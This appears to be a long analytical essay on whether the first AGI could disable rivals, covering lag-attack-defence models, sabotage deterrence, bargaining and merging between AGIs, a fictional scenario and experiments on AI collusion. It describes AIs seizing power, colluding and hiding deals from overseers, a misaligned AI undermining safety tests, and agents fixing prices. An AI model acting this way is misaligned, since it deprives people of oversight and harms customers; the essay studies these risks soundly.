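Suppose takeoff lasts 60 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 20. The first AGI's attack then comes on day 90. If the second AGI lags by 5 days, its defence is ready on day 85 and both survive. If it lags by 15 days, its defence is ready on day 95 and only the first survives. The threshold is a lag of 10 days, the difference between the attack time and the defence time.

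If a defence takes longer than an attack, the first AGI wins no matter how short its lead is. If its lead is longer than the attack time, the attack is over before the second AGI finishes its takeoff, so even an instant defence would be too late.

Since 2024, a second AI developer has usually matched the first within about four months. With that lag, the second AGI survives only if an attack takes at least four months longer than a defence. If the second AGI is a stolen copy that starts a week after the original, the attack needs to take only a week longer than the defence.

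Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about these times into a probability that the first AGI wins, without claiming to know the times themselves. They imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person gives a 70% chance that the lag is longest and the defence shortest, and a 20% chance that the lag is longest and the attack shortest. They give a 1% chance to each of the two orders in which the defence takes longest. The first AGI wins in all four cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. It might also win in some of the remaining 8%, where the attack takes longest.

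The 92% mostly reflects the imagined person's starting assumption that the lag is longer than the attack, so it is not a forecast. Cases in which that holds contribute 91 of the 92 points. In another example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 days and the defence 3 days, and the first AGI's chance of success falls to about 0.3%.

### Why takeoff time cancels out

A longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it doesn't affect who wins. If takeoff lasted 600 days instead of 60, the attack would come on day 630 and the defence would be ready on day 625 or day 635, still five days before or after the attack. This is surprising because Bostrom expects a fast takeoff to produce a single winner and a slow one several competitors.

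It depends on some strong assumptions, including that both takeoffs last equally long. Suppose instead that the second AGI lags by 15 days, but its developers learn from the first and get through takeoff 10% faster.

- If the first takeoff lasts 20 days, the attack comes on day 50 and the defence is ready on day 53. The first AGI wins.
- If it lasts 60 days, the attack comes on day 90 and the defence is ready on day 89. Both survive.

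A longer takeoff gives a follower more time to catch up if it is faster than the leader, but more time to fall behind if it is slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that safety constraints might slow an AGI.

The model also treats the starting gap as fixed, whatever the speed of takeoff. If faster progress shortened the lag, the attack and the defence in the same proportion, the outcome would stay the same. But a fast takeoff might produce AGIs that attack and defend five times as quickly while the second is still 5 days behind. In the first example, the attack would then take 6 days and the defence 4, so the first AGI would win, even though its rival survived the slower attack with the same lag.

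Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which a shortage of resources lets the second AGI survive. Without the shortage, the first AGI needs 100 units of time to attack, and the second arrives 51 units after the first and needs 50 to prepare its defence. The defence would be ready at 101, so the first AGI only just wins. If the shortage makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units, but the defence is ready at 126 (51 + 75).

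The third assumption is that outcomes are certain. A finished defence works against any attacker, even one that has become a thousand times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff matters again if relative strength affects who wins. One formula they suggest gives the leader a chance of

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts.

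In the previous section's example, a three-month lead made the leader 1.19 times as capable as its rival at the slow pace and 8 times as capable at the fast one. If computing power spent on the conflict is proportional to ability and *m* is 2, the leader wins 59% of the time at the slow pace and 98% at the fast one. Another of their formulas uses the difference between C₁ and C₂ instead of the ratio. Under that formula, the leader's chance of winning would rise over time even in a slow takeoff, because the difference grows while the ratio stays at 1.19.

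Takeoff speed probably matters, but a slow takeoff helps protect the second AGI only if it changes the lag between the two AGIs, the time that attack and defence take, or the relative strength of the two sides.

### Why more rivals could mean more caution

In later versions of the model, each AGI decides whether attacking is worth the risk. If victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 40 and a failed attack is worth 10, the leader should attack when its chance of winning is above one in three. If leaving the rival alone is worth only 12, a chance of just over 2% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader usually to attack, because a rival left alone may get in its way or overtake it. The prospect of severe retaliation or of losing valuable trade could deter the leader.

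The second AGI could attack too, but it would win only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time. Attacking would also leave it with no defence if the leader attacked first, so it will normally defend instead.

An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has the same problem. In one example, an AGI is sure that the gap is six months but only 50% sure that it is the leader. If it prepares an attack, a rival may be six months ahead and could destroy it first. A defence would be useful in either position, especially if it is behind.

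Having more rivals also favours defence. To end up alone, an AGI has to divide its effort between its rivals and defeat each one before that rival's defence is ready. With an independent 90% chance against each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only 59% of the time. Rivals with different weaknesses would take even longer to defeat, because one method wouldn't work on all of them. Each additional rival is also another possible attacker, but in the model a single finished defence stops every attacker.

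titotal reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the *P*/*N* model, more rivals reduce an AI's chance of final victory, so an AI that expects many of them should attack early.

The two models differ on whether a lasting defence exists. An AGI that has one doesn't need to worry about how many others appear later. In titotal's model there is no such defence, so an AGI must eventually fight every newcomer.

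A real defence might be somewhere in between. If it stopped 99% of attacks, an AGI would have a 90% chance of surviving ten attacks, a 37% chance of surviving a hundred and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. The AGI could risk waiting in a world with a handful of AGIs, but not in one with hundreds of hostile ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model only one round of conflict, so the defence in their model never faces attackers that keep improving.

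### Whether attack is easier in computer security

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that an attack would take less time than a defence. They rely on research into computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. But a defender who can find nearly all the flaws leaves the attacker with nothing to use. The advantage may therefore shift from the attacker to the defender as both invest more.

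Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side has the same independent chance of finding each one, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. AGIs with plenty of chips might reach the bottom of the table, where defence is easier. But new software keeps adding flaws, and the leader can start searching its rival's systems for them before the rival has an AGI to do the same. During that lag, the leader's AGI would be attacking systems that only humans and weaker AIs had checked.

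Human engineers can reduce this advantage by fixing flaws early. If their work cuts the defence time in the first example from 20 days to 10, the second AGI survives a lag of 15 days. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview had a similar purpose.

The studies that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite date from 2005 to 2019, before AI could do much hacking. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into the systems of a real technology company, Hugging Face, during a test. But stealing data is much easier than permanently disabling a company. A rival with an offline copy of its AGI could start again on other chips, so an attacker would have to find every copy or destroy most of the available hardware.

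Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving countries with leading hacking abilities. They also suggest that a large AI project might use so many AIs to fix bugs that even a top-priority state operation would struggle to break in. Past wars are weaker evidence about AGI, which could run far more attacks at once than human hackers. Even so, breaking in may take only days while permanently disabling the rival takes much longer, and the model's attack time has to include both.

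### What a small lead can buy

If hacking isn't enough, the first AGI needs some other way to overpower its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing to AGI seem to expect that at some level, an AI will dominate every AI even one level below it. An AI at level 30, though, might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

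Work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that countries rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many good weapons, and if robotics progresses slowly, building them could take longer than the lead lasts.

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead can be decisive without being enormous. The American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

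This is good evidence that the side with better technology can win a battle easily. But the coalition had already built its weapons and spent months moving them into place, and Saddam Hussein remained in power after the war. One to three years is also much longer than the recent gaps between leading developers. A lead of a few months would be comparable only if AI made research and manufacturing several times faster, and manufacturing would probably be harder to speed up.

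### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten even a much stronger opponent with terrible damage. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider whether AI could remove that threat in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

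Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to listen for them. But the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors. The defender could respond with decoys, such as loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine.

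Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% each, at least one would still survive about one time in ten.

Missile launchers that move by road are easier targets for AI, which can search satellite images much faster than human analysts. But countries can hide the launchers under netting, build fake ones or make them drive faster. Hacking may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed than a bunker 700 metres underground. However, nobody can rehearse an attack on an enemy's real network, and a president would have to risk hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on an AI's assurance that everything would work.

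Winter-Levy thinks the main danger comes when AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Some improvements would also be hard to notice. A rival can see a new missile shield or a large network of ocean sensors, but it may not know that an AI has suddenly become much better at interpreting existing satellite data. A fast takeoff would increase this danger, although armies would still need time to test new systems and change their procedures.

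Nuclear deterrence makes it unlikely that a lead of weeks would allow one nuclear power to conquer another. It is less likely to prevent attacks on AI projects, because a country might not start a nuclear war over a hacked data centre. Nuclear weapons also don't protect one American company's AGI from another's.

When the rivals are companies in the same country, their government may matter more than any weapon. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, two American companies are only a month behind the frontrunner, which never disables them. Instead, the president orders the frontrunner to shut down its best AI after evidence emerges that the AI has dangerous goals. The government later has most of the frontrunner's computing power sold to a competitor. The scenario is fiction, but governments could intervene in this way, and a company would need to defeat or control its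 own government to prevent it.

### Why a rival might strike first

A lead can cause a conflict even if it is too short for the leader to win one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If other countries believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited.

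Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading country to avoid a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, but the project's power use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race would be close, with little time for safety. The leader also can't stay far ahead unless it stops rivals from stealing its work, but stopping them gives them more reason to attack.

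Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this danger could keep countries in check. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project, by anything from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing data centres. They say MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see more of what happens inside, and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

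There is some precedent for such sabotage. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do so, so the case shows only that leaders might think about an attack.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the chance that each holds if the earlier ones do.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
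- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that sabotage and threats hold back American AI as the theory predicts. They also imply a 42% chance that China carries out serious sabotage, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how sabotage could be fairly likely even if stable deterrence isn't.

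Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so delaying American companies by six months would remove most of the lead. But China would have to slow several companies at once, because disabling one would leave the others close to the frontier. Delaney notes that arriving a week earlier wouldn't bring supremacy. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would have little reason to attack.

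A sudden takeoff could leave China no time to respond, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China both a reason to attack and time to do so.

Deterrence also requires countries to know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Satellite images of a data centre don't show how capable the AI inside it is, and companies already keep some of their best models private. A country could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imagined one. There is also no obvious line that a project must not cross, so the leader could keep expanding in steps too small to seem worth a war.

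Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics of AI deterrence that a superpower wouldn't stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. That may be true, but a country willing to act may not know when to do so, and its sabotage may fail. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that sabotage would succeed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience.

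Katzke and Futerman also think restraint is possible, because a race is so dangerous that each country would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to. In their illustration, both countries get 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. But this result depends on the assumption that winning the race is worth much less than avoiding it. A government that valued winning at more than 10 points would race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't.

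Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay AI progress but probably couldn't stop it for good. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers train powerful systems without huge, easily targeted data centres. Stronger computer security could also make deterrence more dangerous, because countries that could no longer sabotage a project secretly might be able to threaten it only with missiles.

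## Whether rival AGIs would fight, bargain or merge

Countries that could sabotage each other's AI projects might make a deal instead, and so might rival AGIs. titotal doubts that any peace between AGIs would last, and gives the example of two AGIs, A and B, that both plan to defeat humanity and then each other. Each can attack the other now or wait while both grow stronger. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is A's and the second is B's.

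| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **A waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. A therefore does better by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with 20 when both could have had 50 by waiting, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

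Each payoff of 50 is a percentage chance of final victory, since two AGIs that wait are sure to beat humanity and then have even odds against each other. If the other payoffs are also percentages, the remainder in each case is the chance that neither AGI wins, which is 60% if both attack, 39% if only one does, and zero if both wait. So in this example, humans do worst when both AGIs wait.

### How much a surprise attack gains

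The result depends on a very small difference. If a surprise attack is worth 49 instead of 51, an AGI whose rival waits does better to wait too, and mutual waiting becomes stable. Mutual attack also remains stable, because an AGI whose rival attacks gets 20 by attacking and only 10 by waiting.

Which of the two happens depends on what each AGI expects the other to do. If *q* is the chance that B waits, then waiting is worth 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) to A, and attacking is worth 49*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if A is at least 91% sure that B will wait. If a surprise attack is worth 40 instead of 49, A needs to be only 50% sure. The payoff from striking first depends on the same factors that determine the outcome in the lag, attack and defence model, such as how quickly a rival can build a defence, and nobody knows these for AGIs.

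People often manage to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they play it many times, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. That doesn't work if the first betrayal is fatal, since the victim can't retaliate. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the example of two gunslingers who may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They need a sheriff to keep the peace. titotal thinks only another AGI could do this for rival AGIs, and that it would want both of them dead.

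If an AGI gets 49 for attacking a rival that waits, talking might be enough to secure peace. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to agree on peace if coordination were their only problem. But an AGI that intends to attack also wants its rival to wait, because it then gets 49 instead of 20. It would promise peace too, so its rival learns very little from a promise alone.

### Dividing the universe or merging

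The table leaves out deals. A reader of titotal's post suggested that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue ones could agree to make purple ones, or to make 70% red and 30% blue if that reflected their relative power. AI safety writers call such a deal a "values handshake".

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

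Combining the goals takes some care. Let *R* and *B* be the shares of the universe that become red and blue paperclips. If the joint AI maximises 0.7*R* + 0.3*B*, it will make everything red, because each piece of matter adds more to the total as red paperclips than as blue ones. The blue AI would get nothing, so it has no reason to prefer merging to fighting. If the joint AI maximises *R*^0.7 × *B*^0.3 instead, it will make exactly 70% red and 30% blue. The AIs could also write those shares directly into the agreement.

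Both AIs could do better with purple paperclips. If each values a purple paperclip 80% as much as one in its own colour, an all-purple universe is worth 80 to each, compared with 70 and 30 under the division.

To merge, the AIs could agree on a design for the joint AI, build it somewhere both can watch, and hand over their resources to it in small steps. Neither would then gain much by cheating at any one step.

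### Why rational parties still fight

War is wasteful, so two rational sides should prefer to agree on the likely result in advance. In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting leaves each side with $30 on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would inflict losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if it gives A a share between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B. Such a share exists whenever war would inflict losses on at least one side.

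This applies to paperclip maximisers too. Fearon assumes only that each side likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a 50% chance of the whole. An AGI that values twice as many paperclips twice as much meets that condition, so fanaticism alone doesn't make war rational.

An AGI that cared only about total victory would have no use for a share of the prize, but it could still agree to draw lots for the whole. Fearon notes that mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, agrees with him that indivisible prizes are a less convincing cause of war than his other two explanations, private information and promises that nobody can trust.

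If both sides are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or conceal its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russia made few concessions to Japan because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew it was strong enough, but Russia wouldn't have believed Japan if it had just said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

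An AGI that had found a security flaw in its rival's computers would have the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then fix it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that these failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

Even when both sides know everything, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40 to either side, so neither gains by attacking if they split the $100 evenly. If striking first wins 80% of the time, an attack is worth $60, and $100 isn't enough to give both sides at least that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. He thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both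 sides would keep.

A changing balance of power may be more dangerous. Suppose a follower has a 50% chance of beating the leader today but will have only a 10% chance next year. War is worth $30 to it now and less than nothing next year. The leader could promise it $40, which both would prefer to war, but next year the leader would have no reason to pay, so the follower should attack today. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

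To prevent the attack, the leader would have to hand over something worth $30 before the balance shifts. If the follower's chance falls only to 46% in the next year, war will be worth $26 to it next year. A payment of $4 is then enough this year, and the leader can make another next year. A slow takeoff gives rivals more time for such payments, whereas in a fast one the leader might have to give up a large part of its advantage within days. Chips would be an obvious payment, but they would also make the follower stronger.

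Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars. Fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began because of a misjudgement about strength should end once the fighting has corrected it. A war between AGIs that began this way might be short, but one that began because neither could trust the other's promises could continue until one of them was destroyed.

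AGIs might also lose less in a war than people would. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, distinguish wars that harm the AGIs themselves from wars that harm only humans. An AGI with backups and replaceable robots might lose little in a war that killed millions of people. If war cost each side $1 instead of $20, the acceptable splits would run only from $49 to $51. At $20, the two sides can always find a deal unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%. At $1, the limit is 102%, so they could fight because each thought it had a 52% chance of winning.

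### Whether AIs could check each other's promises

Better ways to check promises would help with both of Fearon's problems. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to cooperate much more easily than humans do. People can't show each other their thoughts, but two AIs could exchange their code, or each could give the other a copy of itself to test. An AI that refused might lose deals to others that were easier to inspect.

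Reading the code of a present-day language model reveals almost nothing about what the model will do, because its behavior depends on billions of learned parameters that researchers can't yet interpret reliably. AGIs may be much better at interpreting them, but they may also be better at concealment, and one that could prove its honesty might be able to fake the proof. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the copies the inspector knew about, so a hidden backup could break an agreement between AGIs years later.

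Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI could also rewrite its goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making threats. It might make its promises believable by making itself want to keep them and letting others see that it had done so. It could also make itself want to carry out its threats. If two AGIs both made themselves unable to accept less than 60% of the universe, they would have to fight, although either would earlier have preferred half to a fight.

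AGIs' ability to check each other's promises will probably improve gradually, so early AGIs may be able to do each other serious harm before they can trust each other. A slow takeoff would make that period longer, which could make bargains harder, but it could also make them easier by giving rivals time to adjust to changes in power.

### AIs that are built alike

Rival AGIs with the same goals would have less to bargain about. Their goals may be similar because developers use similar data and copy each other's methods, and many AI systems are altered versions of the same few models. If one company found a reliable way to give an AGI good goals, others would have a strong reason to use it. Until then, developers may try many different approaches because none has worked, and their AGIs could turn out very different.

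Similar training also doesn't guarantee compatible aims. Like copies of a single AGI, AGIs that are built alike could still compete if they served rival owners or each wanted to be in charge.

### A scenario with several superhuman AIs

A single fictional scenario about competing AIs, from the AI Futures Project, covers many of these problems, though it can't show what would happen. In early 2027 OpenBrain, the American frontrunner, is a month ahead of Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph. China's DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

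The alliance between OpenBrain's Agent-4 and DeepCent's Deep-1 resembles a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Both AIs have goals that their makers didn't intend, and each expects that on its own it would end up powerless against the United States. Neither can seize power without the other, so neither gains by betrayal. Agent-4's insights also make Deep-1 much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

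Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph merge as well. Their AI, Elara-3, has roughly the goals its developers wanted. The American government makes Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for dangerous goals. Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as a threat, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on the findings that human scientists consider them ambiguous.

In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a deal. They would leave Earth alone, and the three AIs would divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% to manage for the United States and its allies.

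Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters of space despite their 10% chance of takeover. They can demand so much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

The three AIs enforce the deal by designing another AI, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Suitable chips take nearly a year to manufacture. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a stronger AI. Most world leaders believe that Consensus-1 only enforces an arms control treaty and don't know about the division of space.

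The scenario's author lists several takeaways. A close race gives companies less time for safety but also pushes them to release powerful models early, which alerts the public and the government. Having more leading companies produces a greater variety of AIs, some better and some worse. AIs with good goals benefit from telling the truth and from human support, while those with bad goals can use harmful methods and don't need permission to act. Goals, honesty and good judgement also tend to preserve themselves. An honest AI, for example, helps its developers notice when something has gone wrong and keep its successor honest.

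The last takeaway is close to Fearon's theory. Cooperation can often benefit everyone, but only if the parties can make credible commitments. The AIs rely first on their need for each other, then on inspections and surveillance, and finally on a stronger AI they design together.

Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds the upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He writes that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out well. The author also finds it hard to say whether the deal would hold, and chose that ending largely because it was easier to work through.

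Another group's exercises also suggest that agreements are fragile. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. Several teams often built transformative AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the frontrunner. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it. These findings come from three organisers' recollections, and the players were humans whose goals and options came partly from the game's rules.

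### How AI agents have treated each other in experiments

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

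Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately started a full nuclear war, and it did so once. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the opponent. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict came sooner when both sides found each other highly credible, which is a reason to doubt that trustworthy signals alone would keep the peace.

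Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four, but it was much more aggressive in games with one and won six of eight. This resembles the argument that an AI will attack if it expects to lose by waiting. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

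The same kinds of model don't always behave this way. Payne also summarises a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they lost heavily to hostile opponents as a result, and Claude adapted more flexibly. So one developer's AI might wait in titotal's game while another's attacked.

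In simulated markets, models often end up cooperating at their customers' expense. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) had two GPT-6-Luna agents set prices as competing firms. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. In three of five markets, both firms' prices settled into the range the study counted as collusion, $1.70 to about $2.32, after 13 to 23 rounds. In the other two markets, prices stayed above the monopoly level.

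This apparent secret alliance may partly be bad pricing. When the experimenters replaced one of the colluding firms with a new agent, it started near the highest price it had been shown, which was even worse for customers and above the most profitable level. In another test, five AI sellers could chat with each other, and in every session all five asked the same price. Only one session ended far above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13. The others traded between $86.68 and $90.50, so those sellers gained little from matching their prices.

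Cooperation also depends on how the agents are set up. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents raised prices by 22% when they all ran DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when they all ran a newer closed model. When agents running the newer model were short-sighted, prices fell by 29% instead. Agents also responded to a plain instruction not to collude. Differences between agents didn't always help customers, because a larger model sometimes set a high price and a smaller one followed it.

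At least one AI has reportedly proposed such a deal openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending-machine business. The model later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". People may not always be able to detect such coordination by reading an AI's reasoning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated markets.

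These experiments show that current models can bluff, threaten, retaliate and cooperate without being told exactly how, but the experiments are very weak evidence about whether AGIs would fight. The models played assigned roles for stakes that existed only in the game, and they may have been imitating the many stories about nuclear crises in their training data. They also couldn't inspect each other's parameters or build a joint successor, and those abilities are the main reasons to expect AGIs to bargain better than humans. The results changed a lot with the wording, the deadline and the model, so none of them shows a general tendency of AI.

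### Whether several AGIs are safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several AGIs than with one. If each AGI had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, humanity would have a 10% chance of a good outcome if a single AGI took control. In a large population of AGIs, about a tenth would share those values, and humans might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

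If each of ten AGIs independently has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the probability that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Ten AGIs are then safer than one if having such an ally gives humanity more than about a 15% chance of a good outcome, since 15% of 65% is roughly 10%. If one of the ten is certain to be an ally, the threshold falls to 10%, which seems easy to meet.

But the chances may not be independent. If all ten developers use the same training method, a hidden fault in it would affect every AGI, so either all of them share humanity's values or none does. The chance of having an ally is then 10% again, and humanity gains nothing from there being more AGIs. Different methods would make an ally more likely, but they would also make the AGIs more likely to have conflicting goals.

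People could also die in a conflict that wasn't about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this and say that a high enough risk of lasting conflict could make a single AGI the safer option. Opponents can also exploit an ally that cares about humans by threatening to hurt people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3 loses most of space because of such threats, even though its side would probably have won a war.

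The AGIs might also cooperate with each other and exclude humans, despite Hanson's hope that shared laws will protect human property. Dai argues that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. The other AGIs might therefore exclude the one most loyal to people.

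If the other nine did merge, humanity's ally would face a coalition with nine times its power. By Fearon's reasoning, it might have very little bargaining power. If the ally had a 10% chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the prize, the coalition could offer it almost nothing and still expect it to accept.

But even a tiny share of the universe would be more than humans have ever had. If a coalition promised them 1% of it and kept that promise, humanity would survive. A world with ten AGIs is therefore much more attractive to someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction than to someone who wants humans to decide what happens to most of the future.
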